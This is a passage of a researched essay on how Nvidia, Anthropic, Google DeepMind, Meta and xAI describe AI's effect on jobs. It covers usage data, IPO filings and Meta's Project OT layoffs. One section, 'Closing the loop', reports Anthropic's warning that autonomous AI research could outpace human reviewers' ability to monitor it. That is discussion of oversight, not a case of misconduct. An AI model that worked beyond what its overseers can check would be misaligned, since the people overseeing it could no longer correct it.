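Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Axios in July 2025 that AI would create vastly more jobs, and better ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025) notes that Huang and Amodei both expect AI to become smarter than humans soon, so they disagree about what would be left for people to do. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that Huang called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous", though Amodei's forecast was about half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs, a much smaller number. Quiroz-Gutierrez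 (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, reports that Huang argued in July 2026 that AI is killing tasks, not jobs, and that the bloodbath story gets the future of work "exactly backwards".

The distinction between tasks and jobs is sound, and Suleyman relied on it too, but Amodei already accounts for it in his January essay. He agrees that machines take over tasks first and that the rest of the job can grow. He then argues that AI will take over the remaining tasks, along with those in any new jobs. To answer him, Huang would need to name work that people will still do better or more cheaply than a machine smarter than they are.

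One of Amodei's own examples gives Huang some support, because it shows that a forecast of job loss can fail even when the forecaster is right about the technology. Amodei has pointed out that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI would replace radiologists, and that AI did become better than they are at reading scans. Yet Firstpost quotes Amodei as saying, "There aren't fewer radiologists".

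Huang, who calls Anthropic's warnings ridiculous, isn't a neutral judge either. Nvidia sells more chips if the public welcomes AI, and Amodei has lobbied for years to stop Nvidia from selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia is also one of Anthropic's backers.

### Who decides how much work is left

Calling job loss "intrinsic" to the technology, as Anthropic does, implies that nobody in particular is responsible for it. But in the January essay Amodei described how AI companies produce this property. Earlier machines left gaps for people to fill, such as loading raw material into a machine that makes widgets. AI companies look for the gaps in each model, collect examples of the tasks it fails at, and train the next model on them, so most weaknesses disappear within months.

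Companies do this on purpose. If Claude can't make sense of a supplier's muddled invoices, a business has a reason to keep an accounting clerk, and Anthropic can decide whether to train the next model on such invoices. The developer chooses whom to build for, as with the two products for aircraft mechanics that Acemoglu and his co-authors describe.

Anthropic would presumably answer that if it doesn't train on the invoices, a competitor will. That may be right, but then the job loss comes from competition, which governments can regulate, and only partly from the technology. Anthropic seems to accept this when it supports rules on how quickly workers are displaced. It also writes in the framework that whether people find new kinds of work "depends on the choices we as a society make".

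Anthropic's own record suggests that the claim that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" is also too strong. Anthropic cut off customers in China, which Amodei says cost it several hundred million dollars. In spring 2026 it also kept its Mythos model from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks, and he says this hurt it commercially. Yet he told Bloomberg on April 30 that growth had, if anything, sped up, and that Anthropic was "very far ahead" of its competitors in model quality. Neither decision is quite like refusing to automate accounting, since a rival would automate it the next day. Still, a company with such a lead can show some restraint, at least for a while.

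EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* reports that in early December 2026 Amodei said employment risks may limit how fast the United States deploys AI, but opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry. His position fits the framework, in which Anthropic is willing to slow down to protect jobs once a government makes its competitors slow down too.

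## Anthropic's usage data and share prospectus

Anthropic can check its warnings about job loss against a record of what people asked Claude to do in millions of conversations, which is data few economists have. It publishes its analyses of this data as the Anthropic Economic Index. In the first edition, from early 2025, Handa and colleagues found that 57% of conversations looked like augmentation and 43% like automation. Amodei, a co-author, gave Axios his forecast about entry-level office jobs a few months later.

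### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The researchers used Clio, a tool in which Claude reads users' conversations and gives them only aggregated, anonymous results. Claude assigned each conversation to one of five patterns, and people checked some of its classifications.

| Pattern | What the user does | Counted as | Common uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the whole task | Automation | Business emails, geometry problems |
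| Feedback loop | Reports errors back to Claude until the result works | Automation | Debugging code |
| Task iteration | Refines a draft together with Claude | Augmentation | Web pages, résumés |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation | General education |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check her own work | Augmentation | Almost entirely translation |

Each conversation counts once, whatever its length or value, so a request to reformat a page counts as much as an afternoon spent on a marketing plan. The categories also produce odd results. A teenager who has Claude do his geometry homework adds to the automation share, while an accountant who has lost her job and works through several drafts of her résumé with Claude adds to the augmentation share.

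Handa and colleagues suspect that the true share of augmentation is higher than they measured, because people may rework Claude's answers after copying them out of the chat. But they counted only individual users on the free and Pro plans, not business customers, who have the most say over how many people keep their jobs.

The same paper also measured the share of each occupation's tasks that people used Claude for, which is more informative about jobs. The researchers matched conversations to the Labor Department's list of nearly 20,000 work tasks. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% did in at least three quarters. These figures are generous, since a task needed only 15 conversations from five accounts to count. The researchers concluded that occupations would probably change rather than disappear if AI stayed confined to some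 of their tasks, but that a steady spread to more tasks could cause greater upheaval.

### The augmentation share since 2025

In later editions, Anthropic also measured use through its programming interface, which it describes as mostly business use (Anthropic, 2026). The table covers both products into 2026.

| Edition | Claude.ai chat | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 57% augmentation | Left out |
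| September 2025 | About 50% automation | 77% automation |
| January 2026 | 52% augmentation | Mostly automation |
| March 2026 | 53% augmentation | Slightly more augmentation, much less automation |

Anthropic published the 77% figure in September 2025 and still called automation dominant among business users in January 2026. The chat figures for the two 2026 editions come from PPC Land, a marketing news site, and cover use in November 2025 and February 2026.

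Amodei predicted in May 2025 that companies would move from augmentation to automation within a couple of years or less. Chat use shifted toward automation by September and then slightly back, but this is a poor test of his prediction, which was about companies. People who want Claude to finish a task without them may also have switched from chat to an agent, which would make the remaining conversations look more collaborative.

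Usage through the programming interface is better evidence, but its one large change is hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that augmentation had increased slightly there too, while PPC Land writes that automation "decreased sharply" and attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. If augmentation rose only slightly, most of the uses that stopped counting as automation must have ended up in neither group, which doesn't suggest that businesses were bringing people back into the work. In the same edition, Anthropic highlighted uses in which a person is largely absent, such as software that monitors market positions and proposes investments.

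The series is hard to extend beyond March. For its June edition, Anthropic (2026) grouped chat with Cowork, its agent for office work, and introduced a classifier that labels what each conversation produces.

### From conversations to jobs

None of these percentages is a share of jobs. Suppose a firm has ten accounting clerks, nine of whom each have ten back-and-forth conversations with Claude a day. The manager finds that Claude can do the tenth clerk's work in one long conversation each morning, and lets that clerk go. Augmentation then makes up 90 of the firm's 91 daily conversations, about 99%, even though one of the ten clerks has lost their job.

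Claude's transcripts contain almost nothing about employers' decisions to keep or dismiss workers. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it had lacked "visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and since April it has run a survey about how people think AI is changing their work and opportunities. The survey should help fill this gap, but if it reaches only Claude users, it will miss many of the people who lost their jobs to Claude.

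### McCrory's synthesis

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, combined the usage data with official employment figures. In July 2026 he published an essay on X that brought together 18 months of the company's economic research. Lichtenberg reported that he wrote "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", at least not yet. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was about one job opening per unemployed person, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades.

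National figures like these could hide rising unemployment in a few occupations, so McCrory also compared workers by how many of their tasks people use Claude to automate. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should have risen faster among the most exposed workers, but it had not.

This is good evidence that experienced workers were not losing their jobs to AI in large numbers, but weaker evidence about people trying to start a career, because American statistics class unemployed people by the last job they held. A graduate who never finds a first accounting job does not count as an unemployed accountant. McCrory noted that hiring of young workers had slowed in the most exposed roles, where Amodei expects the damage to begin.

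McCrory attributes the calm to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities. Every occupation in the Labor Department's database includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle, and complex work still needs people to direct it and catch its errors. People who know their field also get better results from Claude and recover better when it makes mistakes. This fits augmentation, but an occupation can shrink a lot even if some of its tasks still need a person. The number of accounting clerks fell by about a third, although computers never took over everything they did.

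McCrory's data rules out only the fast end of the range Amodei forecast, in which unemployment would have reached 10% by May 2026. The forecast has almost four years left to run, so Lichtenberg went too far in concluding that the data undermines the size and timing of the crisis Amodei predicted.

Amodei's and McCrory's forecasts are for different dates, so both could come true, but only if unemployment rises quickly after the summer of 2027. It would have to rise by about two percentage points a year to reach 10% by May 2030. An increase that fast is possible, since unemployment rose by five points in less than two years after December 2007, but a financial crisis caused that increase.

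The two men's explanations conflict. McCrory describes a technology that makes skilled people more productive, while Amodei describes "a general labor substitute for humans". Both could be right if McCrory's description fits today's models and Amodei's fits later ones, but then McCrory's evidence is little reassurance about the 2030s. An accountant's expertise should remain valuable if AI stays good at some tasks and bad at others, but her advantage may not last long if companies keep finding the tasks their models fail at and training the next model on them, as Amodei says they do.

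McCrory makes one large exception to his optimism. He concedes that if AI begins to automate innovation, standard economic models allow for something like the explosive change that worries Amodei. He doesn't expect this soon, but Anthropic indicates in its filing to sell shares that automating its own research is central to its business.

### A market measured in wages

In August, before the filing, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to convince investors its market was worth $30 trillion. That is about as much as the American economy produces in a year, and ten times the combined pay in the 44 occupations that OpenAI's GDPval test covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* compared this figure with earlier companies' estimates and described Anthropic as "counting work".

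Businesses spend far less than $30 trillion on software, so most of that money would have to come from elsewhere. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture capital firm Backed VC, told Fortune that when Claude replaces human work from start to finish, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

This is an investor's interpretation. A kinder one is that Anthropic could earn money from work that nobody is paid to do now. If AI makes accounting much cheaper, for example, small firms that could never afford an accountant may start paying for accounting. But it is hard to get near $30 trillion without counting a lot of existing payroll.

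Companies also use such figures to impress investors, so they should not be read as plans. In 2019 Uber put its market at $6 trillion by counting the value of every mile people travel in their own cars and on public transport, but most people still drive themselves. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. At that rate, it earns about a thousandth of $30 trillion in a year. The $30 trillion figure is better evidence of which work Anthropic hopes to sell than of how much of it Anthropic expects to take over.

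The prospectus is no less ambitious about AI's effect on the economy. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic bet that AI would change the global economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026). In the version it filed on October 26, Anthropic promised investors an "age of miracles", with benefits ranging from shorter lines at the motor vehicle office to possible cures for cancer.

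Anthropic has also committed to spending that it can recover only by selling an enormous amount of AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use of Claude fairly quickly. These commitments make it more expensive for Anthropic to turn away a firm that wants to cut staff.

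### Job loss as a risk to shareholders

Anthropic spends about 69,800 words of the prospectus on risks. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) finds that these include job displacement, but only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He criticizes the company for not counting the harm its products could do to everyone else.

This is partly a complaint about what a prospectus is for, since Anthropic has to tell investors how they could lose money. Even so, the Economic Policy Framework took a strikingly different approach in June, presenting displacement as a harm to workers that Anthropic was trying to limit. In the October prospectus, the accounting clerk's lost job mattered to the extent that it might hurt the share price. Anthropic can be sincere in both documents, but the framework gives a much better idea of what it thinks it owes the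 clerk.

Anthropic does raise one broader economic danger in the filing. It warns that AI used at scale could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", which could erode trust and harm society (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Amodei makes a similar argument in his essays.

Public anger is an easier risk to describe to investors. Shortly before the filing, CNBC reported that the prospectus would discuss the public's fear of AI and dislike of AI companies' actions. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* adds that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was already taking questions from prospective investors in San Francisco.

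Anthropic's own polling found that job loss was the top-ranked worry among both Democrats and Republicans. The share of people worried about it was nearly ten percentage points higher among those with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less. AI companies most want to sell employers systems that can do the work of the more educated group.

Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", Chakravorti notes. This shows that Amodei's warnings could hurt the company, which weakens the charge that they are only advertising, but it doesn't prove that he means them.

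Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and is trying to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". They may both be right, because Nolan compares the filing with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

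Anthropic's legal structure gives it some room to put workers ahead of profit. On the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". That group should include people who lose their jobs to Claude. The seven founders will also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so Anthropic couldn't easily blame outside shareholders for a decision not to protect those workers, though it could still cite competition from other developers.

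### Closing the loop

Mowshowitz identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core business plan in the S-1. He says Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the prospectus, Anthropic plans to stay in business by developing AI that builds AI, which the policy framework cites as a reason for governments to prepare.

Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1 on June 1 and published the paper *When AI Builds Itself* three days later. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reported that Claude was then writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that a typical engineer was shipping roughly eight times as much code a day as in 2024. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Claude's share was 90% by the October filing.

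Engineers still have to decide what the code should do, so AI's role in research is a better measure than its role in coding of how close AI is to building its own successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading less than 1% of the company's AI research in February and that by August its share had reached 26%. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But even if the true share was half as large, it grew very quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

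McCrory expects complex work to keep depending on human oversight, but Anthropic warns investors in the filing that autonomous work could outpace human reviewers' ability to monitor it, as Mills reports. A company could respond by hiring more reviewers, which would be good for employment, or by having AI check the AI. Anthropic also acknowledges that oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity. Chakravorti found no mention of deskilling, the loss of ability in people who rely on a machine, although an accountant who no longer does the books herself may become worse at noticing Claude's mistakes.

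McCrory, who works for Anthropic, reports that AI has had little effect on the labor market so far, while the company tells investors that it plans to automate AI research within the next few years. These statements are compatible because they cover different periods. But McCrory's optimism depends on AI not automating innovation any time soon, so an investor who expects Anthropic's plan to succeed has less reason to share that optimism.

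## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are also trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people, but they talk about work very differently. Google mostly promises to help people with their work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accuses other developers of wanting to automate work. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, thinks nobody will need to work before long.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

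Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the goal of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Another founder, Shane Legg, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book title in 2001, according to Burnell and colleagues. Neither that goal nor the term mentioned jobs. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Legg later helped write Google DeepMind's best-known account of AGI, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023). It rates an AI system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level on most non-physical tasks, including learning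 new skills. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's bookkeeping is compared with bookkeepers' work.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which describes how people and AI divide the work. The last column applies each level to an accounts office.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | General AI that probably makes it practical | In an accounts office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | People do everything | None | A clerk types every entry |
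| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | None, since narrow AI is enough | Software flags a total that looks wrong |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Emerging | The clerk asks for a summary of a contract |
| 3. Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Competent | They sort out a messy account together |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert | AI closes the books and asks about odd items |
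| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional or superhuman | AI closes the books alone |

Better AI makes the higher autonomy levels possible, but Morris and colleagues stress that it doesn't force anyone to use them. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving instructor will want one that the student has to drive. Similarly, they write, people might develop an AGI and choose not to deploy it autonomously.

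Google DeepMind's definition of AGI is much easier to reconcile with a promise to augment workers than OpenAI's is. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a system that only assists people can't qualify, however capable it is. Google DeepMind could build a superhuman AI, offer it only as a tool for accountants, and still achieve its goal.

The scheme doesn't protect accountants, though. Morris and colleagues expect "system designers and end-users" to choose the level of autonomy, but in an office the employer usually makes that choice. An Expert system would do better work than nine out of ten skilled clerks, so a firm that wants better accounts or a lower wage bill would have a good reason to let the AI lead.

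Morris and colleagues expect job displacement at the Expert level, as more industries reach the point where machines can substitute for people. They think the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter fits the next level up, Exceptional, so on their scale the disruption starts before AI meets that definition. They also list "mass labor displacement" as a risk of autonomy level 4, so many workers could lose their jobs even while people still guide the AI.

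The laboratory's 2026 framework instead compares AI with ordinary adults, most of whom have never done a company's accounts. A system could beat the median adult on all ten of the framework's faculties and still be worse at accounting than an accountant. The 2023 scale is therefore a better guide to how close AI is to replacing skilled workers.

Google DeepMind also has much of the control over deciding whether it has built AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits DeepMind's levels with being explicit about autonomy, but points out that the choice of tests, the certification of results and any later changes remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, agreed for a while to let an outside panel check whether AGI had been reached.

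### Hassabis before and after AGI

Hassabis, who still runs the laboratory, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AGI was about five to ten years away. At Davos in January 2026 he gave it roughly a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. If he is right, a student who began training as an accountant in 2026 has about an even chance of starting work after AGI arrives.

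Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sounds calmer about jobs than Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In a June 2025 interview with Wired, he said that new technology tends to create new and better jobs, and that people would still want human nurses even if robots could do some of the work. At Davos, speaking alongside Amodei, he said he expected AI to begin affecting entry-level jobs and internships that year, but also expected more meaningful jobs to appear. He limited that reassurance to the near term and called the period after AGI uncharted territory.

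That seems a fair description of what Hassabis knows. It also resembles Amodei's story about farming, in which machines help workers until the machines can do nearly everything. Amodei makes a grim forecast for that last stage, while Hassabis says little about it. But by Hassabis's own estimate the near term may last only a few years, so his reassurance about new jobs covers a small part of a young accountant's working life.

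Google's marketing also concentrates on the near term. In 2023 the company sold its office AI as Duet AI, a name that suggests partnership even more strongly than Copilot, and renamed it Gemini the next year. In May 2026 it unveiled Gemini Spark, an agent that can draft emails, manage calendars and complete tasks. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Google leans toward automating office work and that Hassabis told Axios AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI. Hassabis thus regards the agents that help office workers with email as preparation for a system with all of those workers' cognitive abilities.

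In its policy work, Google has mainly called for AI training and adoption. Its 2023 paper *An AI Opportunity Agenda* urged governments to prepare workers to use AI and to help businesses adopt it, and in 2024 the company announced a $75 million fund to teach AI skills to a million Americans. This approach is reasonable as long as a worker with AI does better than AI alone. Once that stops being true, knowing how to use AI won't be worth much to an employer, and workers will need something other than training.

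### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg has built Meta's message on a contrast with its competitors. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. He wrote that others in the industry want it "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output".

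He didn't name the others. The description exaggerates OpenAI's position, since its Charter refers only to "most" work, but the part about a dole is fairly close to what Sam Altman proposed in 2021. The contrast has also become less sharp since June 2026, when OpenAI began promising everyone "a personal AGI".

The letter contains no promise about jobs or wages. Zuckerberg wrote that a personal superintelligence would help people reach their goals, have adventures and be better friends. He expected them to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting". People with a private income might welcome that, but an accounting clerk is paid to use productivity software, so less time in it could mean less paid work.

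### More jobs, on one condition

A year later, Zuckerberg discussed employment in an interview with Complex, taped on June 23, 2026. He predicted that there will be more jobs if individuals' productivity grows faster than automation, according to the summary in *Mark Zuckerberg on AI's Job Impact* (2026). He made the argument at length on August 10 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay with the slogan "Invention, not automation".

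Zuckerberg argues that AI's effect on employment depends on whether it automates work faster than it expands what people can do. If automation is faster, people lose their jobs and go through what he calls a "difficult period" while they learn new ones. If people's abilities grow faster, they can take on new work before their old jobs change, and employment may even rise. He writes that "there is no rule" that automation must be faster, and that recent statistics suggest it may not be, though he doesn't identify the statistics.

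He is right that there is no such rule, but it is hard to see how the two sides of the race can stay apart when the same AI drives both. The essay promises everyone a tutor with a PhD in every subject. A tutor that can teach a bookkeeper to do financial analysis can probably do it too, so she learns the skill at about the same time that AI becomes able to do the work. She gains from the training only if employers want to hire her as well as use the AI.

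Zuckerberg argues that computing power will always be limited, so if people can use it to invent enormously valuable things, it will make more sense to use it for that than to automate existing jobs. Suppose an AI needs $5 of computing to do an hour of a clerk's work, and the clerk costs her employer $30 an hour. If inventors bid up the price of computing more than sixfold, her employer saves money by keeping her.

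That could happen, but it conflicts with another of the essay's promises. Zuckerberg wants free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people, and an auction for heavier users that guarantees "the lowest price possible". The expensive computing that would protect the clerk's job would make it harder to give her family a superintelligent assistant. Meta could perhaps use its profits to subsidize personal use while charging businesses a high price, but he doesn't propose that.

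Zuckerberg's other reasons for optimism are more familiar. He points out that app developers and social media creators barely existed a generation ago, and he expects new jobs such as "personal biologists", who would devise individual treatments. He also expects companies to get smaller and more numerous. If the average firm shrinks from 100 people to ten, employment will fall unless there are ten times as many firms. He thinks there are plenty of useful companies left to start, which is probably true, although each of them also has to find customers.

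Zuckerberg offers more immediate help to people willing to do manual work. Meta committed $115 million to a free, five-week training program for data center technicians that guarantees graduates a job at a Meta site, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an 'abundance of jobs'* (Fore, 2026). This is a firmer promise than most AI companies make, but a data center needs relatively few technicians once it is running.

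Zuckerberg writes that he doesn't understand why anyone who thinks AI will eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". Amodei's answer is that somebody else would build it anyway. Zuckerberg wants to spread superintelligence so widely that nobody can dominate anyone else. He argues that trials would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but that justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is now if everyone had one. He may be right about the trials, but it isn't obvious who would then hire a human lawyer. Spreading superintelligence widely is his answer to the concentration of power, and it doesn't help people whose skills everyone else can get for free.

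### Who pays for the assistant

Zuckerberg also claims that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, while Meta builds it for individuals. Meta's business gives this claim some support. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* notes that the company took in $59.36 billion from advertising in a quarter. Meta can therefore make money from a free assistant without selling AI to replace workers, which OpenAI and Anthropic would find much harder.

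But Meta is willing to automate work for the businesses that advertise with it. In a May 2025 interview with the newsletter Stratechery, Zuckerberg described a future in which a business tells Meta what result it wants, connects its bank account and leaves the rest to AI, including making the ads. Copywriters, designers and media buyers do that work today, so his plan looks a lot like the automation he says Meta's rivals want.

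### Project OT and the 8,000 job cuts

Meta's treatment of its own employees is a better test of its message. On an earnings call in January 2026, Zuckerberg said this would be the year "AI starts to dramatically change the way that we work". According to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026), he described investments in tools to help employees do more on their own, which is augmentation by almost any definition.

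That same month, he and his senior managers met at his compound in Hawaii and came up with a more radical plan, which they called Project OT, for "Organization Transformation". Katie Paul of Reuters uncovered it from internal documents and interviews. According to her investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of people, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups would oversee the virtual workers. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, in waves of layoffs in May and November.

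Zuckerberg gave employees a different explanation at a staff meeting before the first layoffs. He said Meta had two major costs, computing and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* also quotes him as saying that getting staff to use AI tools "is not the thing that's driving layoffs". He added, "We'll see how all this stuff trends."

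Cost by itself is a weak explanation for the job cuts. Meta had just raised both ends of its forecast for capital spending in 2026 by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. That increase alone comes to $1.25 million for each of the roughly 8,000 jobs it was about to cut, far more than most employees cost in a year. Meta had also made over $22 billion in profit in the last quarter of 2025, so it could have paid for both the computers and the people, but it chose to spend the money on computers.

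On May 18, two days before the cuts, Meta told 7,000 employees that they would move to new groups working on AI products such as agents. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) quotes a memo from the head of personnel, Janelle Gale, promising "smaller teams" and more rewarding work. Many employees didn't believe that AI was there to help them. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 signed a petition against software that tracked their mouse movements so that Meta's models could learn how people use computers.

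On the night of May 19, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. Meta went ahead with the first wave the next morning and laid off about 10% of its staff. Reuters couldn't establish why he changed his mind, but the agents had been disappointing. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to Meta's data, the agents produced far more code but few more features. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* adds that changes to the code of Meta's AI software platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220% in a year.

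In June, Zuckerberg admitted to employees that Meta had "made mistakes" in the overhaul. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*, expected the overhaul to eventually affect about 20% of the workforce. Zuckerberg also said he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, according to IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026).

Meta has since confirmed that Project OT existed. According to Stan, the company describes it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priorities such as producing training data, and says the deeper cuts were only scenarios it was considering. Companies sometimes make plans they don't carry out, so the 60% figure doesn't prove that Zuckerberg had decided on it. But Meta planned two waves of layoffs and went ahead with the first, so the planning was not purely hypothetical.

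His statement at the staff meeting may still have been literally true. The AI tools that employees already used might not have caused the May cuts, even though Meta was planning for agents that would. But an employee who heard it would reasonably, though wrongly, have concluded that Meta wasn't trying to replace people with AI.

Project OT gives Zuckerberg's forecast some support, because Meta, one of the world's best-funded AI companies, tried to hand its employees' work to AI agents and found that it still needed many of those employees. But the project seriously undermines his claim about aims. He spent four months planning to automate a large part of the work at Meta, after the letter in which he criticized others for wanting to automate all valuable work and before the essay in which he favored invention over automation. He gave up the plan in the spring, when the agents weren't good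 enough, and he hasn't promised not to revive it if they improve.

### Musk's optional work

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in February 2026, the Oman Observer reports. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that xAI's official purpose is to understand the universe, and that SpaceX now lists this aim in its own mission alongside making life "multiplanetary". When Musk launched xAI, he predicted full AGI by 2029, and METR cites this forecast as evidence of the company's intentions.

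Musk makes little effort to present AI as a helper for workers. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that eventually no job would be needed, though people could still have one for personal satisfaction. At a US-Saudi investment forum two years later, he predicted that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years. He compared working to playing sports or a video game, or to growing vegetables at home when you could buy them at the store.

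The vegetables are a good analogy, but they show that work becomes optional only for people with enough income from elsewhere. Gardening is optional for people who can afford to buy their food. Without another income, a clerk who lives on her wages would simply be unemployed because of AI. Musk calls the solution "universal high income", but however rich AI makes the world, a clerk without shares or savings would depend on a government deciding to pay her.

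Altman similarly says that people who don't want to work hard won't have to, but he pairs this with a promise to build tools, not replacements. Musk leaves out that promise, so his message conflicts less with his company's plans.

xAI's plans fit Musk's message. In August 2025, he announced a project to build a software company run purely by AI, called Macrohard as a joke about Microsoft. He reasoned that because companies like Microsoft don't make physical hardware themselves, AI should in principle be able to simulate them entirely. (Microsoft does sell hardware, but other firms manufacture most of it.) Microsoft promotes Copilot as a way to help employees such as accountants do their jobs, whereas Macrohard would have no employees.

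Macrohard is also a harder project than automating tasks one at a time, because a company has to decide what to make, deal with angry customers and notice its own mistakes. Meta's experience suggests that agents can write a great deal of code without producing much that anybody wants. SpaceX told prospective investors in 2026 that it was developing Macrohard with Tesla, Musk's car company, as an autonomous platform, which is considerably better evidence of its plans than a joke on X. SpaceX also sells more ordinary software, and plans to build on Grok Enterprise, xAI's product for businesses.

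### SpaceX's $26.5 trillion market

In the prospectus it made public on May 20, 2026, SpaceX claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion, of which AI accounts for $26.5 trillion, or 93%. Most of that AI market is applications for businesses, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Rockets, satellite internet and mobile service make up the remaining $2 trillion or so.

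This estimate, like the $30 trillion figure Anthropic was preparing three months later, is hard to reach without counting a lot of existing payroll, so it fits Musk's forecast better than it would fit a promise to help employees with their tasks.

It is still a sales pitch, and SpaceX is a long way from capturing that market. Its 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion, mostly from satellite internet. xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year, four times as large as in 2024, and AI accounted for $12.7 billion of SpaceX's $20.7 billion in capital spending.

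SpaceX has a second way to profit from automation. Anthropic is paying it $15 billion a year for computing power through May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Morningstar sees this as a sign that the computers are worth more than xAI's chatbot, Grok. If a firm uses Claude to do its clerks' work, some of what it pays Anthropic may go to Musk, even though Claude competes with Grok.

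### Mechanize, which wants to automate everything

Zuckerberg's description of people who want to automate all valuable work exactly fits Mechanize, a startup launched in April 2025 with the stated goal of automating all work. Its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had worked together at the research group Epoch AI and expected to begin with office jobs. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which other companies' AI agents can practice tasks and receive grades, but it doesn't train frontier models itself.

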